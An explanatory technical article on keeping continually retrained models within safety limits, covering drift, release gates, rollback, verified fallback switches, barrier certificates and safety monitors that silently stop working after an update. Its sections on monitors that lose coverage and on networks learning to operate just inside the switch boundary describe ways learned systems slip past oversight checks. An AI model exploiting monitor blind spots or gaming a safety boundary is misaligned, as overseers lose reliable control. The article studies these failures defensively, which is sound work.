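# Continual retraining of deployed machine-learning models within safety limits

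## What it means to bound a model that keeps learning

Continual retraining means repeatedly changing a deployed machine-learning model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs, using data gathered since deployment. Engineers retrain vehicle controllers, hospital risk models and language models this way. They usually have good reason to, since a model that never changes tends to get worse. But each round replaces a version that people have tested and used with one that nobody has used yet, so the safety evidence from before launch describes a model that is no longer running.

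Bounding a model that keeps learning means setting limits that every version must respect and building controls that keep each version within them. A simple, trusted backup controller can take over from the model. A proof can guarantee that the weights move no more than a set distance. A regulator can approve a plan of changes in advance, or a company can release each new version gradually. These controls limit different things, and much of the difficulty comes from the difference between what a control limits and the harm people want to avoid.

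A hypothetical emergency department uses a model to rank waiting patients. A nurse records each patient's age, complaint and urgency, the model assigns a risk score, and doctors first see the patients near the top of the list. Every month the hospital retrains the model on recent visits. Researchers have tested similar models on real records.

### Why not leave the model alone?

The usual reason to retrain is drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, separate these two cases. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation holds. For example, more elderly patients arrive, but an elderly patient with chest pain is as likely as before to need a bed. Under concept drift, the relation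 changes, for instance because the hospital starts admitting patients it used to send home. Engineers can often spot covariate shift from the inputs alone, while repairing concept drift typically takes new cases with known outcomes, which cost money. Drift can have mundane causes, and Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, mentions new records software that formats the same facts differently and a celebrity's diagnosis that sends worried people to their doctors.

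Developers may also retrain a model for reasons other than drift. They often have little data at launch and much more a year later. They may want to fit the model to local patients, add a new kind of measurement, or extend a tool for adults to children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, considered all of these reasons in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*.

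The alternative is a locked model, whose weights do not change in use. Locking is appealing because the version that runs is the version that passed the tests. It fixes the model's response to a given input, but the inputs keep changing. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used five years of past arrivals at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia to simulate daily admission forecasts. For each day, it compared the sum of the predicted admission probabilities with the number of children admitted. The locked model's error grew from 2.73 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.47 beds to 1.78.

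The locked model's ability to rank patients declined much less. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one, fell from 0.852 to 0.799. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen a modest decline while the bed forecast became badly inaccurate.

Retraining only partly corrects for drift. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that half-yearly retraining at a second hospital in the Perth area cut the average daily error from 7.42 beds to 4.02 over six years. The retrained model's error still grew during that period, although its AUROC improved. They retrained on all past data each time and suspect that this gave recent changes too little weight. Both studies were replays in which nobody acted on the predictions,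 so they leave out any effect a model has on the data it later learns from.

### Continuous learning, batches and stored memories

In continuous learning, the weights change as data arrive, perhaps after every case. In batch retraining, the developer collects data, trains a new version and swaps it in, on a schedule or when a signal triggers it. The difference matters for safety because batch retraining produces a candidate version that people can test before release. If the model that serves patients is also the one that learns, there is no pause for testing. The FDA's discussion paper distinguishes "learning" from "updating", the moment when the new version goes into use. A hospital could therefore let a copy of its model learn every night but release a new version only once a month.

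Some systems change their behaviour without changing their weights. A language model might save notes on earlier cases and look them up when a similar patient arrives. Afdideh and colleagues class this as a change to the model's context rather than its parameters. The weights are locked, but the same question can get a different answer in June than it got in May, so the system is not locked under the stricter definition in the FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, which requires the same output each time for the same input. A cap on weight changes would not limit these changes in behaviour, so the hospital would have to control what goes into the memory or what comes out of the model.

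### The safety envelope and the safe state

The safety envelope is the set of stated limits on behaviour or performance that every version of the model must respect. Each limit is a specification, which is a measurable requirement such as "the model sorts at least 75% of patients correctly in every patient group". A safe state, by contrast, is a condition the system can enter and hold without unacceptable harm.

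Road vehicles are the clearest example. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car can be at rest with the brake on whatever has gone wrong in the driving model.

An emergency department cannot stop, because patients keep arriving. The closest it can get to a safe state is to switch the model off and have nurses order the queue by the standard triage scale. Two notes in ISO/TR 12489, which the IADC Lexicon reproduces in its *Safe State* entry, apply here. The first is that some safe states exist only while someone continuously controls the process, and manual triage lasts only as long as there are nurses to do it. The second is that a state that is safe for one function can raise the risk for another. A system that falls back to manual triage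 too readily takes nurses away from treatment.

Good average performance cannot replace a safe state, because an average summarizes many past cases and does not describe the condition of one system now. If a model ranks patients correctly 95% of the time, that figure doesn't show which of tonight's patients it has placed too low. Where engineers can define a physical safe state, they can try to guarantee that the system will always reach it, however poor the learned model turns out to be. They cannot define one for most rankings, diagnoses and written answers, so the envelope has to consist largely of statistical limits, and its safety depends on which statistics they choose.

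### One update from start to finish

Suppose the hospital begins its scheduled March update by gathering February's visits and waiting to learn which patients needed intensive care. Other teams retrain when a measure of drift crosses a threshold. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes both approaches as brittle, because a setting that suits one period triggers retraining too often or too rarely in another. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) instead forecast how well the current model and its possible successors will perform. Because retraining costs money and a new version carries its own risk, they retrain only when the expected gain covers the cost. They usually have at most ten to twenty past datasets and models on which to base the forecast.

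Next the hospital trains the model, either on only the newest visits, to keep up with a changing world, or on the full history, to guard against catastrophic forgetting. This is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. For example, a network trained only on February's coughs and fevers might get worse at handling heatstroke, and the hospital wouldn't find out until cases arrived in summer.

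The updated model, called the candidate, must pass the release gate, a set of tests and decisions, before it replaces the current version. The hospital scores both versions on visits that neither has trained on. These visits must be recent because conditions may have changed since an older test set was collected. Many gates require only that the candidate not be much worse than the current version. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss on a measure that the test tolerates. With a margin of one percentage point, the test must show, at a stated level of statistical confidence, that the candidate's accuracy is less than one point below the current version's. Some authors use "non-inferior" more loosely. In the children's hospital study, Williams and colleagues called monthly retraining non-inferior to weekly because the difference, 2.73 beds against 2.57, was not statistically significant.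 Without a margin fixed beforehand, that verdict can result from too little data as easily as from real equivalence. Even with a margin, small tolerated losses can add up over many updates.

A candidate that passes goes into staged release, which expands its real use in steps, with a check at each one. It first handles one shift's patients, then a week's, then everyone's. In full operation, a component called a safety monitor watches it and can raise an alarm, block an output or trigger the fallback, a simpler trusted procedure that takes over. In this hospital, the fallback is manual triage. If engineers fitted the monitor to the previous version, the same alarm may no longer indicate the same problem. Data from March's visits accumulates for the next round of retraining. The contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) puts the same loop for cars under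 one heading, "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment".

### A better average and a worse group

Suppose the March candidate adds blood-test results, which only some patients have, and the hospital tries it on 1,000 past visits. The envelope requires 75% accuracy in every group.

| Patients | Number | Current version correct | Candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With blood tests | 800 | 640 (80%) | 720 (90%) |
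| Without blood tests | 200 | 160 (80%) | 130 (65%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 850 (85%) |

Overall accuracy rises by five points, so a gate that checks only the bottom row would release the candidate, even though accuracy for patients without blood tests has dropped ten points below its limit.

These figures are made up, but *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a simulation on 78,475 emergency visits. It compared an update that added laboratory data with ordinary retraining on the old inputs. Each model flagged the 20% of visits it scored as most likely to end in admission. The ordinarily retrained model flagged 18.8% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results. The model updated with laboratory data flagged 4.2% of them, although it caught more admitted patients overall. On 100,000 stays at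 a second hospital, the figures were 22.6% and 4.9%.

The mechanism is easiest to see in the linear version of their model, where a patient's score is

score = w·x + h(a + v·z) + b.

Here x holds the original measurements, z holds the laboratory results, and h is 1 if the patient has any results and 0 if not; w, a, v and b are learned. The new middle term is zero for untested patients, but it can raise the scores of tested patients competing for places on the same list. A seriously ill, untested patient can therefore drop off the list without any change in their condition.

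Splitting the results by group at the gate would expose this failure, but a candidate can still get cases wrong that the old version got right, even in a group whose average holds steady. Researchers call these cases negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of open language models and found no single signal that predicted the flips across all of them. The old model's low confidence only partly explained them, so a gate cannot rely on re-checking only the answers that model was unsure about.

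### Four places where a control can act

A control can act on the training data, the weights, the release decision or the deployed model's outputs. Siddappa and colleagues' experiments involve all four.

A hospital can control the training data by choosing the time window, discarding doubtful records or rebalancing groups. Siddappa and colleagues tried hiding the laboratory results of a random 30% of the tested patients during training, so that the model would also learn to score people without them. Such controls affect the model only indirectly, and adding data does not reliably improve it. Hatherley cites work in which additions to a training set lowered overall accuracy or performance for the worst-off group.

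A control on the weights limits how far training can move them. One method adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the new weights and a reference set of weights. In another variant, Siddappa and colleagues froze the original model and trained only an extra term for the laboratory data. This keeps untested patients in the same order relative to one another, but tested patients can still move above them, so even freezing the original weights does not guarantee that the overall ranking stays the same. Of the remedies the team compared, those that protected the order of untested patients helped only a little.

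Control over the release decision means choosing which candidate model, if any, goes into use. The team scored each candidate by giving equal weight to AUROC and to agreement with the old model's correct orderings. This rule is more careful than accuracy alone, but it still selected updates that moved untested patients down the list, because both halves of the score were averages over all patients.

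The most effective method adjusted the model's outputs. The team kept the updated model's scores but reserved for untested patients the share of alerts they would have received under ordinary retraining. This recovered most or all of the loss at both hospitals with almost no trade-off. The weakness of this kind of control is that it can't protect a group nobody has thought to define.

### Why rollback may not restore safety

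The natural response to a bad update is to roll back to an earlier version. This usually works in ordinary software, but rolling back a learned model restores its old weights but not the conditions they were fitted to.

In the Perth children's data, a hospital that rolled back to its launch version in 2024 would have had an error of 10.6 beds a day. Rolling back a few weeks would raise error much less. Over the five years, error averaged 2.57 beds with weekly retraining, 2.73 with monthly, 4.08 with yearly and 5.86 with three-yearly. Whether rollback is a remedy therefore depends largely on the age of the earlier version, but a sudden change can make even a recent version out of date. Performance at the second Perth hospital deteriorated most in the quarter in early 2022 when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19.

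Models age in other fields too. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a fraud-detection test in which retrained versions of a model beat the original in every later period. But each retrained version also declined over time, so it would have become a steadily worse version to roll back to.

Rolling back a model can also disrupt the work of the staff who use it, because for them it is another update. Accuracy figures don't measure this effect. Staff learn when to trust a model by working with it, and Hatherley describes evidence that an update disrupts this knowledge and lowers the joint performance of staff and model until the staff adjust. If the records software has changed since the old version was in use, that version may also process its inputs incorrectly.

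So an earlier version needs to pass the release gate again, on current data, before anyone relies on it. While it is being tested, the emergency department still needs an ordered queue. Nurses can provide one immediately by triaging manually, as long as enough of them are on shift and still in practice.

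## Neural controllers with a verified fallback

Engineers can sometimes calculate the last moment at which a fallback can safely take over a vehicle or an insulin pump, because they have equations for what the machine will do afterwards. Nobody can do this for an emergency department returning to manual triage. Where the calculation is possible, a neural network can keep learning on the job, as long as the fallback always takes over in time. NASA flew adaptive controllers in piloted aircraft without proof that the fallback would always do so, and in both programmes described here, taking back control in time turned out to be a hard part of the problem.

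### Adaptive control in the X-15 and the F-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that could reach the edge of space. Its control surfaces worked well in thick air but hardly at all at 350,000 feet, so no fixed control setting suited a whole flight. One of the three aircraft therefore had a controller that adjusted its own gain, the amount by which it moved a control surface for a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller was designed to raise the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then hold it there. It adjusted one gain for each axis of rotation, between a fixed minimum and maximum.

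Over 65 flights, only two persistent faults affected the system's performance, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. The system measured small, rapid oscillations to detect whether its gain was too high. A large, fast command could saturate the electronics and mask those oscillations, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one could leave no control in the other. On two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

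On 15 November 1967, about a minute after an X-15 launched, an electric motor in an onboard experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, report that three minutes later the pilot, Major Michael Adams, said he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin in an inverted dive, and seven seconds after that the adaptive system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later and Adams died. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to disengage the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation, but he was under an extremely high workload and seems to have forgotten. They also fault ground control,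 which kept telling him he looked good after he had reported malfunction lights. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* notes that an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15 design.

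In 2006 NASA tested a heavily modified F-15 in which neural networks learned during flight, and this time software could disengage them automatically. The networks added corrections to the pitch, roll and yaw commands. Every 0.0125 seconds a learning rule adjusted their weights according to the remaining difference between the aircraft's motion and what the pilot had asked for. The engineers capped the size of the weights and set dead zones so that small differences caused no learning. If the aircraft left a preset range of speeds, altitudes, angles or accelerations, it reverted to its conventional control software.

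That last protection was too slow. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, simulated a fault in which the network suddenly commanded a sustained pitch-up. The range limit disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test the limit never tripped. The team added a "floating limiter", a slowly drifting window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could follow. If the command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge of the window, where the limiter slowed it and stopped the learning. If it stayed at the edge for a tenth to a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, the conventional software took over. With this limiter, the simulated peak was about 2.3 g.

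The flights had mixed results. NASA's engineers used the control software to freeze one of the tail surfaces and asked two pilots to fly in formation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that learning generally improved the pitch response and, in one case they analysed, cut unwanted roll by about 30%. But one pilot ran into roll oscillations in two of the three failure settings. On a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, he rated fine control in roll 7 both times. With the network off, he had rated fine tracking 4 and 3 in the same settings. A later analysis found that a larger value for one roll weight would have restored the normal response. The network hadn't changed that weight because the roll errors were within the dead zone, the limit that kept it from overreacting.

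The engineers had tuned the floating limiter's settings in a simulator until it handled the faults they tested. Stronger protection would work for any fault in the network, including ones nobody has thought to test.

### How the Neural Simplex Architecture works

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) builds on Simplex, an older design that pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified one. In the original design, once the simple controller takes over, it stays in control until someone manually re-enables the other. Phan and colleagues use a neural network as the unverified controller, retrain it after each takeover, and then return control to it automatically.

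The system repeats the following steps, typically several times a second or faster:

1. The network receives the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and outputs an action.
2. A switch calculates where that action would leave the machine one control period later, and whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there.
3. If so, the machine carries out the action. If not, the fallback takes over at once and the network's action never reaches the machine.
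4. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps producing actions in "shadow mode". A simulator works out what each would have led to, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trains on rewards and penalties, updates the weights at every step.
5. When a return condition holds, the network takes control again with its new weights.

This is continual retraining in very small batches. The system collects examples all the time but changes the weights only while the network is not controlling the machine. The condition for returning control to the network is the closest thing to a release gate, and it is a light check. In two of the three case studies, the system simulates the retrained network for ten steps and returns control if no step would cause another takeover. In the third, it only checks that the machine is far enough from any obstacle.

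A network can learn to avoid dangerous actions if its training examples include those actions with a penalty attached. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that the controller has to balance on a moving cart. After a million training steps with each dangerous action replaced by the fallback's safe one, the network still output an action that the switch would reject in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the dangerous action and penalized it, the network did so in none. Both results held for two learning algorithms, probably because a network trained only on safe actions never receives a signal that its own choices were bad. Adding the penalty does not make the machine less safe, because the machine does not have to carry out an action for the network to learn from it.

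### Why the proof does not depend on the weights

Let x be the current state of the machine. Let f(x, a) be its state one control period later if it carries out action a, and let β(x) be the action the fallback would choose. The designer has to find a set of states R, the recoverable states, with two properties:

- No state in R is unsafe.
- If x is in R, then f(x, β(x)) is also in R.

The second property implies that the fallback can keep the machine in R forever once it is there. The switch accepts the network's action a only if f(x, a) is in R.

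Suppose the machine is in R. The switch accepts the network's action only if the next state is in R. If the switch rejects the action, the fallback acts, and the next state is in R by the second property. The same argument applies to every later state, so a machine that starts in R never leaves it and therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the same switch remains valid however much retraining changes them. Even a random network could at worst leave the fallback in control most of the time. Some other monitors rely on certificates calculated from the network, which retraining can invalidate. The condition for returning control to the network can't break the proof either, provided that the first action after the return has to pass the same test as any other.

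The guarantee holds only if the equation f describes the real machine, the sensors report its true state, the switch and fallback work in every control period, and the machine starts in R. If a pedestrian steps out within the vehicle's stopping distance, the vehicle is already outside R and the guarantee no longer applies.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², the network can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the switch checks every 0.1 seconds. The fallback needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from speed v, so R contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. The fallback keeps the vehicle in R because braking reduces the required distance and the actual distance by the same amount.

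From 10 m/s the fallback needs 10 metres, but a switch that waited until the wall was 10 metres away would be too late. The network might accelerate for a full control period before the next check:

distance covered in that period = 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

speed at the end of it = 10 + 2 × 0.1 = 10.2 m/s

stopping distance from that speed = 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.40 m

total = 11.41 m

Assuming the worst possible action, the fallback must therefore take over if the wall is less than about 11.4 metres away. If the switch checks the network's actual output and that output would hold a steady speed, the fallback can wait until 11.0 metres. More frequent checks would also reduce the margin.

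Suppose rain reduces braking to 4 m/s² and the switch isn't updated. Stopping from 10.2 m/s now takes 10.2² / (2 × 4) = 13.01 metres, so the fallback should take over about 14.0 metres from the wall. The old rule triggers it 2.6 metres too late, and in the worst case the vehicle would hit the wall at about 4.6 m/s. Neither the network nor the switch has changed, so comparing the network's old and new versions would not reveal the problem.

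### What retraining achieved in simulation

Phan and colleagues tested their design on three simulated machines. The first was a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. Its fallback controller braked to a stop, turned the rover to a random safe heading and drove on until the network could take over again. At top speed the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop, and with the safety margins it had to keep about 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle. The network regained control once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which prevented rapid switching between the two controllers.

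The second was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the fallback turns the pump off. A state counts as recoverable if blood sugar will stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The third was the pendulum. The team deliberately undertrained the pancreas and pendulum networks so that they would make mistakes to correct.

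| | Rover | Artificial pancreas | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the full system | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Runs with a takeover | 456 | 250 | 28 |
| Control periods under the fallback | 70,974 | not reported | 4,477 |
| Network alone, before retraining: runs with an unrecoverable action, out of 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 976 |
| Network alone, after retraining: the same count | 8 | 0 | 0 |

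For the last two rows, the team ran the old and new networks from the same 1,000 starting points without the fallback. Performance also improved. The rover reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865, and average reward rose 2.9-fold for the pancreas and 2.7-fold for the pendulum.

The rover's 70,974 periods under the fallback total almost two hours of simulated driving, or about 16 seconds for each run that had a takeover. Training during this time was unusually productive. When the team instead continued the original training for another 3 million updates, the network still output an unrecoverable action in 78 of 1,000 runs. Training after a takeover concentrates on situations where the network has just gone wrong, whereas ordinary training starts from random positions.

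The rover did not improve steadily, though. After 20,000 updates it caused fewer takeovers than at the start, but it ran out of time in 49 runs, up from 35, and earned a lower average reward. The proof protects the rover from collisions during such a setback but does not prevent the setback itself.

The pancreas results need more caution. All 250 runs with a takeover were impressively among the first 400, but the paper reports only 61 updates to the network, which is hard to reconcile with a method that updates the weights in every control period under the fallback. The guarantee also covers only low blood sugar. The healthy range in the study is 4 to 11 mmol/L, but only levels below 4 count as unsafe. With the pump off, blood sugar can rise past 11 without violating the guarantee, so a patient could not stay on this fallback indefinitely.

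In all three studies, the simulated machine followed the same equations that the switch used for its predictions. The results therefore show that retraining can work when the switch is correct, but not how the system would perform if the machine behaved differently from its model.

### A switching rule from a barrier certificate

For the vehicle, the recoverable states follow from a formula for stopping distance. Most machines have no such formula, and computing every state they could reach in the next control period can be too slow during operation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the machine's state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. Any state with a positive h is therefore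 recoverable.

For the vehicle, h could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 10 m/s and 11.41 metres from the wall, h is 1.41 metres, and one period of full acceleration reduces it to zero.

In general the switch has to estimate what h will be after one control period, η, if the machine carries out the network's action u. It does this with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the current value of h and its rates of change:

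ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + h′η + h″η²/2 + …

The designers calculate in advance the largest error this estimate could have, λ(u). The fallback takes over if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) is zero or less, or if the state is so close to the machine's operating limits that the error bound might not hold. The switch only has to evaluate a polynomial, which had 41 to 92 terms in their tests. Their proof treats the estimate for the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period. Strictly, that needs a further argument, because h could fall below zero and recover within the period, although this is unlikely to matter over a few milliseconds.

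Damare and colleagues applied the method to a microgrid, a local electricity network that can run with or without the main grid. The neural controller had to keep the voltage from a set of solar panels within 3% of 480 volts, with a conventional voltage controller as the fallback. They tested three combinations of solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery on an industry-standard power simulator, with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds.

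A switch that takes over too early is safe but wastes the neural network's abilities. To check for this, the team used a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. The switch intervened after 127.4 control periods on average, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. The network was worth keeping in control because, in the first configuration, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. In 100 ordinary runs per configuration, the network never caused a takeover.

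To get mistakes to train on, the researchers had to attack the network. They searched 100,000 starting states per configuration for small disturbances that would make it output a dangerous action, and found eight, six and five in the three configurations. All of them caused a voltage violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the switch in place.

They then retrained the network on these cases one after another. A setting called m determined how long the fallback kept control. The network could regain control only when h, at its current rate of change, would take at least m periods to reach zero. With m at 2, the fallback was in control for 40 to 56 periods in total, depending on the configuration, and the retrained networks still failed on some of the attacks. With m at 4, the total was 95 to 128 periods, at most 0.41 seconds, and the networks handled every attack. They also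 became slightly faster in ordinary use, at 60.4 milliseconds in the first configuration. Longer takeovers gave the network more time to learn but also kept the slower controller in use for longer. The final test reused the attacks from the retraining, so it doesn't show whether a new search would have found others.

Retraining on an ordinary laptop was nearly fast enough to keep up with the controlled machine, finishing on average 0.285 milliseconds after the return condition held, less than a tenth of a control period.

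Damare and colleagues found that training on the fallback's actions worked about as well as training on the network's own actions in shadow mode, which seems to conflict with the earlier pendulum experiment. But they also added each rejected action, with its penalty, to the training examples, which the failed pendulum method did not do. That probably explains the different results, and it would mean that training on the penalised mistakes is essential.

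### When the physical model is wrong

The wet road is an example of drift in the machine's physics rather than in the network's data. Brakes also wear, batteries age and patients' bodies respond differently to insulin from one month to the next. Retraining may help the network adapt to these changes, but the switch still uses the old equations. Phan and colleagues mention that a pancreas controller may perform badly because its training did not match the real patient's physiology. The same mismatch would make the switch miscalculate which states are recoverable.

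Damare and colleagues measured how far their equations were from the detailed power simulator. The largest voltage difference in the first configuration was 0.08%, which is small compared with the margin in the dummy-controller test, where the switch intervened on average 0.46% below the limit. But the proof does not account for this error, and the simulator is itself a model of a real microgrid.

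Bomben, Smolka and colleagues had a similar problem with real hardware, on an F-15. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes their attempt to run a model of the forces on the airframe as an onboard safety monitor, but the model needed more memory than the flight computer had. They later concluded that it wouldn't have been accurate enough either, since they had to keep adjusting its limits after comparing it with flight measurements. They used the model on the ground instead and flew only manoeuvres for which it predicted a worst-case load within 70% of the design limit.

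The simplest remedy is to set the switch for the worst case, which here is wet-road braking of 4 m/s². The switch would then be safe in both conditions, but on a dry road the fallback would take control 2.6 metres earlier than necessary. This works only if someone can identify the worst case, since the rule would fail again on an icy road.

Another remedy, which Damare and colleagues propose as future work, is to learn the physical model from data for the parts of a system that engineers can't describe. The proof would lose some of its appeal, because the switch would rely on a second neural network and the guarantee would depend on that network's weights. If engineers retrained the network as conditions changed, each new version would need its own evidence.

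### Learning that moves towards the boundary

A network can also learn to operate closer to the limit. In the rover study, the network lost 20,000 points for an action that triggered a takeover and gained 10,000 for reaching the target. Every other step lost points in proportion to the distance from the target, and keeping well clear of obstacles earned nothing extra. A network trained this way learns where the switch intervenes, and if the shortest path runs just outside that boundary, the scoring favors that path.

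This is harmless if the physical model is correct, since the proof covers every state in R, including those at its edge, but it can be dangerous if the model is wrong. For example, the vehicle's original network might usually start braking 20 metres from the wall. On a wet road it stops in time without help, so the error in the switch never matters. After months of retraining for speed, the network starts braking at 12 metres, and the vehicle now depends on a switching rule that leaves it 2.6 metres too little room to stop. Retraining has made a crash more likely, even though the proof is as valid as before.

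How much this matters depends on the task. In the microgrid and the artificial pancreas, the reward is highest near the middle of the safe range, so better performance usually means more distance from the limits. For the rover, speed and distance from obstacles can conflict. Phan and colleagues count takeovers but do not report how close the retrained rover passes to obstacles, so the count could be falling because the network keeps farther away or because it has learned to stay just inside the boundary. An operator would need to track the distance as well. The X-15 controller is an extreme case because it was designed to operate close to instability, and it had little margin left when its measurements were wrong.

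### Tasks without a known fallback

The proof requires a verified fallback and a set of states from which it works. An aircraft in flight can't stop, as a car usually can, and a fallback that is safe for an undamaged aircraft may not be safe for a damaged one. When the F-15's networks disengaged, the aircraft reverted to conventional control software, which NASA had designed for an aircraft with all its control surfaces working. The project was meant to help pilots fly aircraft with failed control surfaces, and the fallback was weakest in those conditions.

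Outside physical control, there is usually no equation f from which to calculate R. Engineers can still make the system switch to a simpler procedure, such as manual triage, but they have to set the threshold for switching from past cases, so they cannot prove that the switch will happen in time.

### Aviation rules on learning in operation

Aviation regulators have concentrated on models that stop learning before they fly. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. It covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* the same year. The roadmap treats the safety assurance of "learned" AI, which is fixed in use, and "learning"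 AI, which continues to change, as separate problems.

A controller like Neural Simplex would count as learning AI, but its safety depends on parts that are fixed. A manufacturer could therefore ask a regulator to approve the switch and the fallback once, and then accept any later version of the network. The manufacturer would have to show that the physical model remains accurate for as long as the aircraft is in service, including in bad weather, with worn parts and after damage.

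## Safety monitors fitted to one version of a model

A safety monitor stays valid after a model update if the update changes nothing the monitor relies on. The switch in a Neural Simplex controller stays valid because it does not depend on the network's weights. Most monitors for learned models rely on either the kinds of mistakes the model makes or its internal values. Retraining can change both, and the monitor then keeps running with no sign of a fault.

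### What a monitor can depend on

Some monitors depend only on the physical system. A valve that opens when a boiler reaches 10 bar works equally well whichever version of the software controls the burner. It goes out of date only if the boiler changes.

Other monitors depend on the model's pattern of errors. Engineers at the hypothetical emergency department might find that their triage model makes most of its mistakes on patients with missing measurements, and have a nurse check all of those patients. Retraining might then teach the model to cope with missing measurements but cause it to underestimate how urgently patients on a new drug need care. The nurse would still be checking the patients with missing measurements rather than those on the new drug.

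Monitors can also depend on the model's exact weights or on its activations, the numbers its intermediate layers compute from an input. An update can break such a monitor even if the model's answers stay the same, because different weights and activations can produce the same answers. A monitor that uses activations to predict the model's mistakes can break if an update changes either the activations or the mistakes the model makes.

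### A better model in a worse system

Suppose a model errs on 2% of cases and its monitor catches 95% of the errors. Retraining halves the error rate, but the monitor catches only 60% of the new version's errors. Over 100,000 cases:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 2,000 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Errors the monitor catches | 1,900 (95%) | 600 (60%) |
| Errors that get through | 100 (0.10%) | 400 (0.40%) |

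The share of cases in which an error gets through is the error rate × (1 − the catch rate). The model has improved, but four times as many errors now get past the monitor. To let through only as many errors as before, the monitor would have to catch 90% of the new version's errors.

A lower catch rate isn't always bad. If retraining had only removed 1,000 of the errors that the monitor used to catch, the monitor would catch 900 of the remaining 1,000, and 100 would get through as before. So if the monitor still treats each old error as it used to, at least 300 of the 400 errors it now misses must be negative flips, which are errors that the old version did not make. A release gate that compares only error rates would not detect them. The alarm log would also be misleading, because the fall in genuine alarms from 1,900 to 600 looks like progress.

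### What a barrier function proves about a controller

Engineers can train one neural network to control a machine and another to serve as its safety certificate. The certificate is a barrier function h like the one in the microgrid study, except that it covers the learned controller instead of a fallback that never changes. Let π(x) be the controller's action in state x, with f(x, a) again the state one control period later. The function has to meet three conditions:

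- h is zero or more in every state where the machine can start.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- h(f(x, π(x))) ≥ λh(x) in every state x that is not unsafe, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

By the same step-by-step argument as for the recoverable states, h never falls below zero, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

Retraining replaces the controller π with a different function. The conditions on starting and unsafe states still hold because they don't involve the controller, but the last condition has to be checked again for every state.

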